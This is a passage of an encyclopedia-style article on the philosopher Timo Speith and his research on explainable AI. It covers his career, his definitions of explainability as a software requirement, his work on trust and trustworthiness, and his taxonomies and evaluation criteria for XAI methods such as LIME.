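# Timo Speith: career and work on explainable AI

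## Who is Timo Speith, and how did he come to explainable AI?

Timo Speith is a German philosopher and computer scientist who works on explainable AI and machine ethics. He is a fixed-term lecturer at the University of Bayreuth, at its chair for philosophy, computer science and artificial intelligence. On his university page, *Dr. Timo Speith*, he limits his research to AI systems that already exist ("non-sci-fi") and mentions ancient philosophy and the philosophy of science as further interests. He has written most of his work with other people. Of the 32 publications in the university's June 2026 list, *Veröffentlichungen "Speith, Timo"*, he wrote only four alone, including his dissertation.

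Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the workings and outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of the demand for it comes from machine learning. Programmers write conventional programs as instructions that other programmers can read. A deep neural network instead depends on a very large number of numerical settings, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples. People can't simply read off what these settings mean, so an engineer can inspect every number in the network and still not know why it ranked one job applicant below another. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box.

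Speith's doctoral thesis, *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (2023), is about machine explainability, which covers any artificial computing system, learned or programmed, and not only neural networks. One of his first examples, the Volkswagen diesel scandal, involves no AI. It showed that even experts can find it close to impossible to understand what the software in an ordinary car does. He asks what autonomous cars will be like if ordinary ones already cause this trouble. He also argues that in a liberal democracy, judges and politicians who take advice from a machine need more than a bare number or probability. Someone must be able to audit the system and justify its results, at least in principle and on request.

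In explainable AI, a stakeholder is anyone with an interest in a system, such as its developers, its users, a regulator, a manager deciding whether to buy it, or a person affected by its output. Speith says that one of his core theses is that different stakeholders need different explanations. He said this in Speith and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Timo Speith* (2025), an interview that Barbara Steffen of the company METAFrame Technologies conducted at an interdisciplinary AI conference. A developer wants to find errors, while a layperson may want to check whether a prediction was discriminatory or based on an irrelevant detail. A hospital manager considering a diagnostic system has different needs from either. In the same interview, Speith describes his "personal AI mission" as making AI comprehensible and beneficial to every stakeholder.

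XAI has disappointed Lena Kästner, who holds the Bayreuth chair at which Speith works. In the abstract of her Munich talk *Beyond the Hype* (2026), she writes that XAI helps in some cases but has not delivered the broad benefits it seemed to promise.

Speith's other field is machine ethics, which studies how to constrain machines so that they behave in morally acceptable ways towards people. Following the philosopher James Moor, he notes that the field ranges from building morally motivated limits into a system to giving a machine full moral capacities, with all that would imply about autonomy and free will. He regards the second project as science fiction and works on the first. He looks for constraints that are formal and unambiguous, so that a programmer can turn them into an algorithm. His recurring example is a medical-care robot that understaffed hospitals might use with patients. In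 his thesis, he argues that machine ethics and machine explainability need each other, an idea that goes back to his first paper.

### From Saarbrücken to Bayreuth

Speith earned a B.A. in philosophy, an M.Sc. in computer science and then a doctorate in philosophy, all at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. He began working on explainable AI in late 2017, while still a student, with the philosopher and computer scientist Kevin Baum and the computer science professor Holger Hermanns. Their paper *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back* appeared at a conference on AI and mathematics in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2018. Their second paper, for a workshop later that year, sketched a formal framework. They wrote a third for a special issue of a mathematics and AI journal, but withdrew it after the reviewers asked for revisions.

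In August 2018 Speith submitted his master's thesis, *A Framework of Verifiable Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. Its central idea became the second part of his dissertation, whose subtitle is the title of the Fort Lauderdale paper, so he followed a single line of thought from 2017 to 2023, though it changed along the way. In the dissertation's foreword, he writes that the master's thesis "was not perfect" and that he dropped a large part of its ideas, completely rewrote and simplified the formal apparatus, and tried to make the result readable for philosophers, since the dissertation, unlike the master's thesis, was not a computer science thesis.

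By May 2019, Speith was a research assistant at Saarland University's chair of theoretical philosophy (Baum 2019, *EIS at Saarland University's Open Day*). Ulrich Nortmann supervised his doctorate and reviewed it with Marija Slavkovik. At some point the funding ran out, and Speith thanks Holger Sturm and others for enabling him to stay at the institute of philosophy. He passed his last examination on 1 June 2023.

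By then he had already left Saarbrücken. Kästner had been a junior professor there from 2019 and became professor in Bayreuth in 2022, according to the University of Bayreuth's *Prof. Dr. Lena Kästner*. Speith followed her that year. A team introduction for the new chair, the University of Bayreuth's *Prof. Lena Kästner* (2022), lists him as "PostDoc", although his doctorate was still months away. He credits Kästner with giving him the chance to finish it without much pressure.

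Speith is still at Bayreuth. idw's press release of 14 October 2026, *KI-Ethik auf dem Prüfstand* (2026), names him among the Bayreuth researchers behind a new paper and as a member of the university's AI Responsibility Centre. The University of Bayreuth (2026) had announced the centre that August. It is led by Niklas Kühl, a professor of information systems, and combines his discipline with law and philosophy. Speith's lectureship is fixed-term, but the university's page gives no end date.

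### The EIS project

Most of Speith's collaborations have been part of one project, Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS). Saarland University, TU Dortmund University and the University of Bayreuth ran it jointly, with researchers from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. Its website describes the project's question as how explainability helps a system meet society's legitimate expectations, such as helping people make responsible decisions. The researchers expected no single answer, because whether an explanation is adequate and whether it leads to understanding depend on the case. They therefore set out to build a "context-sensitive framework" to guide scientists and policy-makers.

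The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, paid for EIS in two stages. A planning grant of €149,900 ran from April to December 2019, according to the foundation's *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)* entry. The full grant of €1,859,990 ran from 1 May 2021 to 31 May 2024, according to a second foundation entry. The foundation funded eight research alliances in the competition, with around €12 million in total, according to TU Dortmund University's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*.

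The German Research Foundation (DFG) also funded Speith's dissertation through TRR 248, a collaborative research centre on "perspicuous computing", which roughly means computing that people can understand. Hermanns works on the same subject.

Speith was first a doctoral student and later a postdoctoral researcher in the Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) project, whose team page lists him under both philosophy and computer science. According to the project's online record of its early activities, much of the work in 2019 and 2020 took place outside the university. He spoke about the design of AI to a Lions Club in Neunkirchen, joined Baum and the psychologist Markus Langer in a forum discussion with the candidates for mayor of Saarbrücken, and took part in a workshop at a Protestant church office in Hanover on whether computer science should have a professional code of ethics. At the university's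 open day, he gave a talk on the dimensions of machine explainability and ran a workshop on how machines learn.

In the summer of 2019, EIS took a panel on the trustworthiness of "artificial experts" to conferences in Rome, Bochum and Athens. Baum, Hermanns and Speith wrote one of its four papers, *Why Explainable AI Matters Morally*. That September, on Jeju Island in South Korea, Speith and Maximilian Köhl presented a paper on explainability as a software requirement. In March 2020, Speith spoke at a Fraunhofer institute for industrial mathematics in Kaiserslautern on whether fair algorithmic decision-making is an "unrealizable dream or actual possibility".

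Speith also taught undergraduate courses in these years, including an introduction to machine ethics and machine explainability and a seminar on digital dystopias. With his late colleague Daniel Oster, he taught an undergraduate course on artificial intelligence and a seminar on ontological grounding, a topic in metaphysics. After the full grant began, Speith wrote for the project's blog about its internal reading group, which in August 2021 was discussing LIME, a widely used technique for explaining the individual predictions of an opaque model.

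### Collaborators

In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, Speith credits Baum with introducing him to explainable AI. The first versions of the dissertation's framework came out of their joint projects, and Speith doubts that he could have written the thesis without their conversations. He also says he owes Hermanns many conference visits and the opportunity to study computer science in the first place.

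Langer is an industrial and organisational psychologist, and his influence is easiest to see in the experimental work. In 2021 he, Speith and four others published *Spare Me the Details*, a study of how different kinds of information about an automated interview affect job applicants' reactions to it. Speith left this study out of the dissertation, but psychology has evidently influenced him. He remarks in Speith and Steffen that philosophers find it logical that people should want explanations and benefit from them, but that experiments often show otherwise. An explanation can even lower people's opinion of a system, because it shows them which factors went into the decision. His evidence for this is an earlier study by Langer and two other psychologists.

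Kästner, who led EIS, brought the philosophy of science to the project, particularly the study of mechanistic explanation, which explains a phenomenon through the parts that produce it and how they work together. She dates her interest in explainable AI to her time in Saarbrücken, from 2019 on, so Speith had published on the subject before his future head of chair took it up. Eva Schmidt, professor of theoretical philosophy in Dortmund and another of the project's principal investigators, studies what counts as a reason to believe or do something. Speith wrote a 2022 paper with Schmidt, Baum and Susanne Mantel on responsibility and explanations that give reasons.

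The link to software engineering came from outside EIS. Larissa Chazette and Wasja Brunotte, then in Hannover, work in requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system has to do and how well. They and Speith published a definition and model of explainability in 2021 and an extended version the following year. A large part of the 2021 paper was a systematic literature review. Speith wanted to use the review's results in his dissertation and ended up redoing nearly all of it.

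### Workshops, a manifesto and recent projects

The Hannover connection also led Speith to organise workshops. In 2021 he, Brunotte, Chazette and three colleagues launched the International Workshop on Requirements Engineering for Explainable Systems (RE4ES) alongside the main international conference on requirements engineering. He presented a paper at the second workshop in 2022 and signed the welcome to the third in 2023 with a mostly different group. In 2024 he and three members of that group, Jakob Droste, Verena Klös and Maike Schwammberger, edited the proceedings of a Workshop on Explainability Engineering (ExEn). Small workshops like these are important in a young field because they give people from software engineering who care about explanations a regular place to publish.

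He also co-wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto published in *Information Fusion* in 2024 that sets out open challenges and directions for interdisciplinary research. Luca Longo led the work, which has nineteen authors. Those after Longo are listed alphabetically, so Speith's place near the end doesn't show how much of the text he wrote.

Since his doctorate, Speith has worked on a wider range of subjects. In 2024 alone, he published with various co-authors on explanations for computer hardware, how German and Chinese guidelines treat explainability, and the debate over rights for robots. In 2025, he co-wrote *Deepfakes in Criminal Investigations*. Lorenz Meinen is the first author, and the other six authors include Schomäcker, Kästner and Kühl. Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to pass for real, and investigators may encounter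 them as evidence. The five-page paper appeared in a conference volume on computer-mediated communication. It proposes directions for research, so it belongs to the early stage of a project.

His most recent paper, from 2026, is about AI ethics as a whole. The University of Bayreuth lists Astrid Schomäcker, a philosopher at the same chair, as first author and Speith as second. Five of the six authors had been on the EIS team and have kept working together since the grant ended, and the Volkswagen Foundation is again among the funders. The paper answers critics who call AI ethics useless, or worse, a way for powerful companies to avoid regulation. According to idw, its argument is that these critics lump together activities with different aims. Some AI ethics produces knowledge about the moral and social properties of AI, some communicates that knowledge, and some applies it in research, education,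 building systems or governance. A company's ethics guidelines may well have little effect on what its engineers build, but that does not make teaching or research on AI ethics equally useless. Speith says in the release that he and his co-authors want to find out which approach suits which purpose, and are not defending AI ethics from one particular angle.

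## What does it mean to require that a system be explainable?

A company buying a hiring system can write "the system must be explainable" into the contract, but that requirement is too vague for any engineer to build to or test. A complete log of the system's calculations might satisfy it, and so might a short letter to each rejected applicant. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum et al., 2019) addresses this problem. Speith co-wrote it with five others, and he and Maximilian Köhl presented it on Jeju Island.

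Software engineers distinguish functional requirements, which state what a system does, such as ranking job applications, from non-functional requirements, which state how well it must do it. Security and usability are standard examples of non-functional requirements, and Köhl and colleagues added explainability to the list. They asked how engineers can find out what people want when they demand explainability, write it down precisely and check whether the finished system provides it. Their long-term goal was a standard procedure for certifying software as explainable.

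### Explainable to whom, and in what respect?

Their definition has two steps. First, an explanation E of some matter X is a piece of information that makes any representative R of a target group G understand X with respect to an aspect Y, when R processes it in a context C. Second, a system is explainable for that X, Y, G and C if and only if some means M can produce such an E in C. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) restates this definition and compares it with later ones.

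Köhl and colleagues sketched how this might work in an imaginary hiring scenario, and hiring is a good case for seeing why the variables matter. Suppose a system ranks an applicant too low for an interview. She and a developer both want to know why, but the two requirements could look like this:

| Part of the requirement | Rejected applicant | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Matter (X) | Her low rank | Her low rank |
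| Aspect (Y) | What in her application counted against her | Whether the model relied on an irrelevant input |
| Target group (G) | Applicants without technical training | Engineers who maintain the model |
| Context (C) | Reading a rejection email at home | A debugging session with access to the data |
| Means (M) | A recruiter or an automatic letter | An analysis tool |
| Possible test | Can she say what would have raised her rank? | Can the engineer find a fault that a colleague planted? |

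A chart of the model's internal settings might make sense to the developer but not to the applicant. The same system can therefore be explainable to developers but not to applicants.

Bohlender and Köhl, two of the six authors, published a closely related definition in the same year, in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019). Their example is a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity, because a traffic message reported an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer could find this reason in the message log, but an average driver couldn't. For the driver, a symbol on the map at the site of the accident might be enough. The means M can be anything that produces the explanation, including a manual or a human expert, so a firm could meet the applicant's requirement by training its recruiters to explain the rankings.

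The phrase "any representative" means that a system can still be explainable even if one driver can't read maps. It also gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the requirement. For example, Bohlender and Köhl mention a spoken explanation, which is useless to a deaf driver. Whether it still counts as an explanation for drivers depends on whether a typical member of the target group has to be able to hear.

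Bohlender and Köhl admit that their definition moves the vagueness from "explanation" to "understanding", but they think understanding is easier to clarify, since psychologists and cognitive scientists already study it. A person's feeling of having understood doesn't count. What she can do afterwards is better evidence, though it can mislead too, because an engineer given a ready-made fix can repair a bug without understanding it. In a 2024 paper, Speith and colleagues still call the lack of clarity about what it means to understand an AI system a "roadblock to progress" in the field.

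In *Exploring Explainability* (2021), Chazette, Brunotte and Speith loosened the definition. They call a system explainable in some aspect, to an addressee and in a context, if and only if there is an explainer who enables the addressee to understand that aspect by giving a body of information. "Enables" is weaker than "makes", so if an applicant skims a clear letter and misses the point, that is not evidence against the system. Leue and colleagues require even less, only that an explanation contribute to understanding, because explaining often takes several exchanges. They also want the definition to cover whether an explanation is correct, which seems right, since a false but plausible story can satisfy people as much as a true one.

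### What explainability helps and harms

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith also wanted to know how explainability affects the rest of a system. They searched 18 conferences, workshops and journals, in fields ranging from software engineering to the philosophy of technology. They kept 104 of nearly 20,000 papers and found another 125 by following citations to and from those papers, for a total of 229. The three selected papers independently and agreed closely (0.81 and 0.87 on a statistical measure where 1 is perfect agreement).

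They then took the results to two workshops. Six philosophers and psychologists brought their own definitions of explainability, compared them with those in the literature and reached a consensus that led to the definition above. Seven requirements engineers received a list of the qualities that explainability might affect, with the plus and minus signs removed, and judged the effects for several sketched systems. The outcome was a catalogue of 57 qualities. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, in *Supplementary Material for Journal Article "Explainable Software Systems"*, list the papers behind each effect. The numbers for some of the qualities are:

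| Quality | Papers reporting a benefit | Papers reporting a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders' trust | 100 | 12 |
| Debugging | 25 | 0 |
| Usability | 22 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 7 | 15 |
| Privacy | 5 | 9 |
| Security | 3 | 9 |
| Trade secrets | 0 | 5 |

A paper counts here if it mentions the effect, whether or not anyone measured it, so the numbers are a better guide to what researchers believe than to how large the effects are. An explanation can do harm by disclosing information that helps people attack or game the system, or that a company wants to keep secret. It can also persuade users to accept a wrong suggestion. A model that is simple enough to understand may predict less well, although explanations can also help developers improve a model's accuracy.

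Six of the 57 qualities came only from the workshop with the engineers: adaptability, complexity, extensibility, maintainability, portability and real-time capability. People who write about explanations had apparently thought less about those who maintain them. Explainability makes all six qualities worse in at least some respects. For instance, when lending rules change, someone may have to update the explanation module of a bank's software along with everything else.

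Engineers therefore have to weigh explainability against other requirements. According to *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, Köhl and colleagues proposed doing this with a softgoal interdependency graph, a diagram in which engineers enter the desired qualities and mark where one helps or hinders another. The catalogue provides entries for this graph. It works as a checklist, though, and doesn't show how much accuracy a particular hiring system would lose by being made explainable.

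*Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) added a reference model, a template of what engineers should consider during requirements analysis, design and evaluation. The paper is about software in general, not specifically AI.

The idea can also apply beyond software. Bohlender and Köhl meant their definition to cover systems with physical parts, and Speith's 2024 work deals with explanations for computer hardware. A chip can be as opaque to its buyer as a neural network, and one still has to ask what about it needs explaining, to whom and in which context.

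### From an explanation to a satisfied stakeholder

The catalogue records that explanations help with fairness or debugging, but an engineer also needs to know how. Markus Langer, Daniel Oster and Speith, who share first authorship, and their colleagues offer a model of this in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021). They sort stakeholders into five classes: users, such as doctors, judges and recruiters, who act on a system's output; developers; affected parties, such as patients, job applicants and defendants; deployers, who decide where to use the system; and regulators, who include ethicists and lawyers as well as politicians. One person can belong to several classes. Later papers have adopted the scheme. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), for example, uses it in work on the EU's AI Act.

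A desideratum is something a stakeholder wants from a system. Langer and colleagues collected 29 of them from more than 100 publications, including usability, safety, legal compliance and the ability to hold someone responsible. Their model starts from a desideratum that the system doesn't yet satisfy. Suppose a regulator wants a hiring system to be fair. An explainability approach, which is any method or procedure for providing explanatory information, might produce a list of the inputs that most affect the ranking. The regulator studies the list and comes to understand the system better, which affects how far the desideratum is satisfied. If the regulator is still not content, the process can start again. Context influences how easily information leads to understanding and how much the understanding helps.

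Langer and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a system can satisfy a desideratum. A system satisfies fairness substantially if it is fair, and epistemically, for a given stakeholder, if she is in a position to tell whether and how far it is fair. Explanations can always help with epistemic satisfaction, but whether they also help with substantial satisfaction depends on the desideratum. A user who understands a recommendation can decide more autonomously, so the two kinds of satisfaction are closely linked for autonomy. They aren't for compliance with ethical principles, because knowing that a system breaks a principle doesn't stop it from doing so.

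Speith has also written about fairness itself. In Speith and Steffen, he says that explanations may contribute to fairness directly, serve only to find faults, or not help at all, depending on what one means by fairness. For example, if fairness includes giving a rejected applicant reasons that she can contest, explaining the decision is part of treating her fairly. If it means that equally qualified men and women get interviews at the same rate, an explanation can at best help a developer find out why the rates differ.

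The chain from approach to satisfaction can break at any link. A method may provide information that is irrelevant to the desideratum. The information may be too technical for the person who gets it, or give her only an illusion of understanding. Langer and colleagues suggest checking whether people understand a system by asking them to predict what it will do, explain which information it uses, or draw how they think it works. Even a regulator who understands that a system is unfair may lack the power to change it. The model is most useful when an explanation fails, because a developer can look for the link that broke rather than conclude that explanations are useless.

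Some desiderata don't deserve to be satisfied. An applicant may want to know why she scored badly on a selection test, but the answer could let later applicants game the test. The driver of an autonomous car may want it to save her even if that harms other people. Langer and colleagues leave such cases to ethics and law.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind their list of desiderata is thin. Most of the publications only claim that explanations help. Where a publication didn't state which stakeholders held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues assigned it themselves, mostly by common sense.

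### Trust and trustworthiness

Langer and colleagues hold that explanations satisfy desiderata by producing understanding. Trust is an awkward case for this view. Speith says in the interview that an explanation can raise people's trust in a system even when it offers no insight into how the system works. His evidence is a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues with "placebic" explanations. A deployer who only wants people to accept a system could be happy with such an explanation, even though nobody would have understood anything. Langer and colleagues can answer that the desideratum on their list is appropriate trust. An empty explanation doesn't help users who waste time supervising a system because they trust it too little, or users who trust it so much that they follow it when they should challenge it.

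In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), Kästner, Langer, Speith and colleagues go further and doubt that engineers should aim at trust at all. They challenge the widespread assumption, which they call the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis, that explainability is a suitable means of getting stakeholders to trust a system. Some experiments support the hypothesis, but René Kizilcec found that too much information eroded trust, and Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues found that explanations either made no difference to trust or reduced it.

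Speith's job-applicant experiment, *Spare Me the Details*, is also part of this evidence. Kästner and colleagues cite it with two other studies for the finding that information about what an automated selection procedure analyses can have both good and bad effects, for instance on how fair people think the procedure is. The experiments rule out the assumption that more information is always received well, but they are indirect evidence about trust, because an applicant might find an automated interview unfair and still trust it to measure what the employer wants to measure.

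Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system completely. She may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system. Or the explanation may reveal a fault, in which case lower trust is desirable. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on user trust, takes up this last point, arguing that explanations can help people recognise wrong predictions as well as correct ones, and that researchers who only want to increase trust neglect the wrong ones. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a literature review, found that the empirical results do not make clear when explainability contributes to trust or which explanations help which stakeholders.

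Kästner and colleagues propose that engineers aim at trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that a person has towards a system. They call a system trustworthy, for a particular stakeholder and context, exactly when two conditions hold:

(a) the system works properly in that context, and  
(b) the stakeholder's belief in (a), should she form one, would be justified.

People's trust in a system can differ from its trustworthiness. A judge may trust a system for assessing defendants that is in fact racist, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system even though she knows it is reliable.

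Their first argument for prioritizing trustworthiness is practical. Developers can make a system work and supply evidence that it does, but trust also depends on advertising, friends' opinions and experience with other systems. Their second argument, a moral one, is that a court is likely to do less wrong with a trustworthy system than an untrustworthy one, whether or not anyone trusts it. They add that people tend to lose trust in a bad system when it fails, and that a good system can earn trust over time.

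The practical argument is convincing. The moral one works best where people have to use the system anyway. If doctors can ignore a diagnostic system and do so because they distrust it, patients don't benefit from its good qualities. Langer and colleagues themselves say that the worst case for a deployer is when people reject a system that works properly.

Explainability can help meet condition (b). A new cancer-detection system may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist the justification she lacks. Kästner and colleagues stress that this is a point about knowledge and justification, so experiments on how people feel about explanations can't refute it.

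However, the argument depends heavily on how trustworthiness is defined. In the interview, Speith describes it more simply, as the actual reliability or functionality of a thing. Under that description, condition (b) no longer applies, so the system is as trustworthy to the oncologist as to the engineer, and an explanation can make it more trustworthy only if someone uses the explanation to improve it. An explanation would still help the oncologist find out whether the system deserves her trust, which may be enough for the argument.

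In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi argued that explainability fosters trust, focusing mainly on medical AI. They understand trust as relying on something without monitoring it. An explanation fosters this trust when it justifies a doctor's belief that the system is trustworthy, so that the doctor can stop monitoring it. Their view is closer to that of Kästner's group than readers might expect from the papers' titles, because both are concerned with justified belief. By contrast, the experiments that cast doubt on the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis mostly measure people's attitudes, whether or not those attitudes are justified.

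### Objections from requirements engineering

In *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) object to the classification from which Köhl and colleagues started. They bring together the perspectives of lawyers, end users and machine-learning engineers and conclude that explainability is an essential functional requirement. Their view has some merit, since a button that shows an applicant the reasons for her ranking is a function that a developer can build and test like any other.

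Chazette, Brunotte and Speith expect engineers to turn broad quality goals into functions. In their 2022 example, a smart home that should be comfortable dims the lights when its owner is tired. Similarly, a button that shows applicants an explanation is a function meant to make a system explainable. If the contract requires only the button, the system can meet that requirement even if no applicant understands the explanation.

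Other researchers still call explainability a non-functional requirement but widen what it covers. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) argue that it goes beyond making a system's behaviour and decisions interpretable, and they identify three further types of need for explanation. Jakob Droste, who edited workshop proceedings with Speith that year, also worked on *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, a survey of 84 people. Their most common needs for explanation concerned how to interact with the software and how it behaves. Much of this has little to do with opaque models, which supports Speith and his co-authors' decision to define explainability for software in general.

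The more serious difficulty is writing the requirement down. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) note in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that an explainability requirement has to state who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form and detail, and how to check it. Nobody can test the result if the requirement states too little, but developers may be unable to build a system that meets it if it states too much. Asking users what they want is of limited help, because most people say yes when offered an explanation, as the disadvantages don't occur to them.

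Obaidi and colleagues wrote a guideline listing ten properties of a good explainability requirement and built it into a tool that uses a language model to draft and check requirements. Six requirements engineers wrote requirements 23.5% faster with the tool. Eighteen software developers rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality between those written with the tool and those written without it. With so few participants, the time saving is only just statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality. Still, the study suggests that engineers can learn to specify explainability, and most of what they have to specify corresponds to variables in the 2019 definition.

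Someone also has to check whether a system meets such a requirement. In *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) argue for audits that draw on several disciplines. Speith is again a co-author, as is Stefan Hessel of a law firm in Saarbrücken. Sometimes developers can best respond to a request for an explanation by changing the confusing function or interface so that users no longer have to ask. The tool that Obaidi and colleagues built has a separate type of requirement for such changes.

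## How should methods for explaining AI be classified and judged?

After engineers decide what a system must explain and to whom, they must choose a method for producing the explanations. So many methods exist that researchers publish taxonomies to keep track of them, and there are now many taxonomies too. When Speith (2022) wrote *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, he knew of six papers from 2021 alone that presented one. The taxonomies he reviewed share only three distinctions.

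An ante-hoc method builds a model that people can understand from the start, such as a small decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions. A post-hoc method explains a model after training, for instance by picking out training examples that the model assigns to a class with high certainty.

A post-hoc method is model-agnostic if it works on any type of model. One such method changes the income on a loan application to see whether the decision changes, which requires only the model's inputs and outputs. Model-specific methods use the internals of a particular type of model. Grad-CAM, for example, works on convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition. It uses their last convolutional layer to make a heatmap of the areas of an image that contributed most to its classification.

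A local explanation, such as a Grad-CAM heatmap, concerns a single output, while a global one concerns the model's overall behaviour. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is a global method. The user chooses a concept, such as "striped" or "female", and TCAV measures how much it influences the prediction of a given class. Speith reports in his thesis that TCAV's inventors tested a model that recognises doctors in images and found that "male" influenced its predictions significantly more than "female" did.

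These distinctions aren't strict. A decision tree with thousands of branches counts as ante-hoc explainable, but nobody can understand it as a whole, so it may also need a post-hoc explanation. A person could still follow the path that led to a particular result.

### LIME and its labels

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanation) in 2016, and it helped to revive interest in the whole field. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a cat. LIME divides the photograph into patches, makes many copies with different patches blacked out, and runs each copy through the network. If the probability of "cat" falls from 90% to 40% whenever the ears are missing but hardly moves when the sofa is missing, the ears mattered and the sofa didn't. LIME estimates this for all patches together by fitting a simple model to the network's answers, for example a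 linear model with one weight per patch. In the notation that Speith takes from Ribeiro and colleagues, the explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $g$ is a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models. $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on inputs close to $x$, with $\pi_x$ defining closeness. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, such as the number of non-zero weights. Without it, LIME might return a model too large to read. The selected $g$ is called a surrogate model. Because it is chosen to imitate $f$ only near $x$, it may be useless for the next photograph, just as a straight line can match a short stretch of a curve and be far off elsewhere.

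LIME is simple enough that one would expect people to agree on what kind of method it is. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, one of which was the stakeholder paper that he had written with Langer and others. He chose papers that he considered representative and says that this was "by no means a systematic review". He found four approaches:

- Samek and Müller sort methods mainly by how they work, for instance by perturbing inputs or by using the model's structure. Speith recommends this functioning-based approach to people who want to develop new methods.
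- McDermid and colleagues sort mostly by result, which can be a surrogate model, a measure of how important each feature was, or a set of examples. This suits developers who already know what kind of explanation their users need.
- Five papers take a conceptual approach and describe each method along several separate dimensions, such as local or global. Speith recommends it for a solid overview and for interdisciplinary work, although Sokol and Flach's version has more than 30 dimensions, which is too many for an overview.
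- Four papers mix these approaches. They divide post-hoc methods into explanation by simplification, by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

Speith thinks the mixed approach is best for newcomers because the papers that use it cover so many methods. But he warns that it is misleading, because its four categories look mutually exclusive even though LIME plausibly belongs in all of them. Newcomers are the readers least likely to notice this problem.

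Labels for LIME vary. Angelov and colleagues call it a surrogate model, and Samek and Müller list it under "explaining with surrogates". Belle and Papantonis list it under "explanation by simplification", which means the same thing, though a reader could easily think that LIME simplifies the original network. McDermid and colleagues classify it as a feature-importance method.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which both measure how much each input feature contributed to an output, are harder to classify. McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT works by perturbing inputs and Integrated Gradients by using gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input. Samek and Müller instead say that DeepLIFT uses the model's structure and Integrated Gradients perturbs inputs. Integrated Gradients could plausibly be given either label because it calculates gradients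 along a line from a blank input, such as a black image, to the real one.

### Three remedies

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that keeps the conceptual dimensions and adds functioning, result and output format. A method can have more than one entry in a dimension. In this taxonomy, LIME is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local. It works by perturbation and produces both a surrogate model and a measure of feature relevance. This removes most of the confusion about LIME, because its labels describe different aspects of it. It doesn't settle the dispute over DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, because their conflicting labels belong to the same dimension and someone has to decide which is right.

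His second proposal is a database of methods that anyone could search and sort by these dimensions. For example, a psychologist could look up every method that presents feature relevance visually. He also suggests a decision tree for choosing a method. Its first question might be whether the system already exists or is still to be designed. Separate trees could cover high-stakes applications and the needs of researchers from outside computer science.

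Speith admits that even all three together won't cover every case, and that his taxonomy is only a first step for researchers from other disciplines. He also says it lacks a dimension for fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation represents what happens inside the model. That is a serious gap for anyone choosing a method for a court or a hospital.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, carried out a systematic search, which Speith had not attempted. They looked for work from 2010 to 2021, reviewed over 70 surveys, described more than 50 of them and merged their terms into one taxonomy. They also classified more than 50 methods in a table, which partly serves the purpose of Speith's database, although readers can't sort a printed table and it soon goes out of date.

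Schwalbe and Finzel also recommend surveys for beginners, practitioners and researchers. They suggest a long 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues for practitioners and researchers, whereas Speith considers mixed taxonomies best for newcomers and singles out this survey among them. Schwalbe and Finzel deliberately don't analyze who receives an explanation and why, so a developer would still need something like the stakeholder model to use their taxonomy.

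### Comprehensibility, fidelity and assessability

Knowing what kind of method LIME is doesn't tell a developer whether to use it. In *How to Evaluate Explainability?* (2022), a workshop paper on which his thesis builds, Speith argued for three criteria for judging explanatory information. It is comprehensible if people can understand it. It has fidelity if it accurately describes the system, for instance the real reasons for an output; it may leave out details but must not be false. It is assessable if it lets someone judge whether the system has a desired property, such as fairness.

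He supports the last two criteria with a hiring example. Two systems rank an applicant called April last, one because she has poor grades and no experience, the other because she is a Black woman. People can't tell the systems apart from her rank alone. They need an explanation that is true of the system and relevant to fairness.

In an earlier version, the third criterion was permissibility, which requires the system itself to meet standards such as fairness and safety. Speith changed it because he wanted to evaluate explanations, and a good explanation may well show that a system is unfair. In the thesis, he scores nine methods or families of methods. Several produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to the output.

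| Method | What it does | Comprehensibility | Fidelity | Assessability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change impact analysis | Changes an input and compares the outputs | + | − | + |
| LIME | Fits a simple model around one input | + | −− | + |
| Vanilla backpropagation | Uses gradients to highlight important pixels | −− | + | − |
| Guided backpropagation | Does the same but ignores negative gradients | − | − | − |
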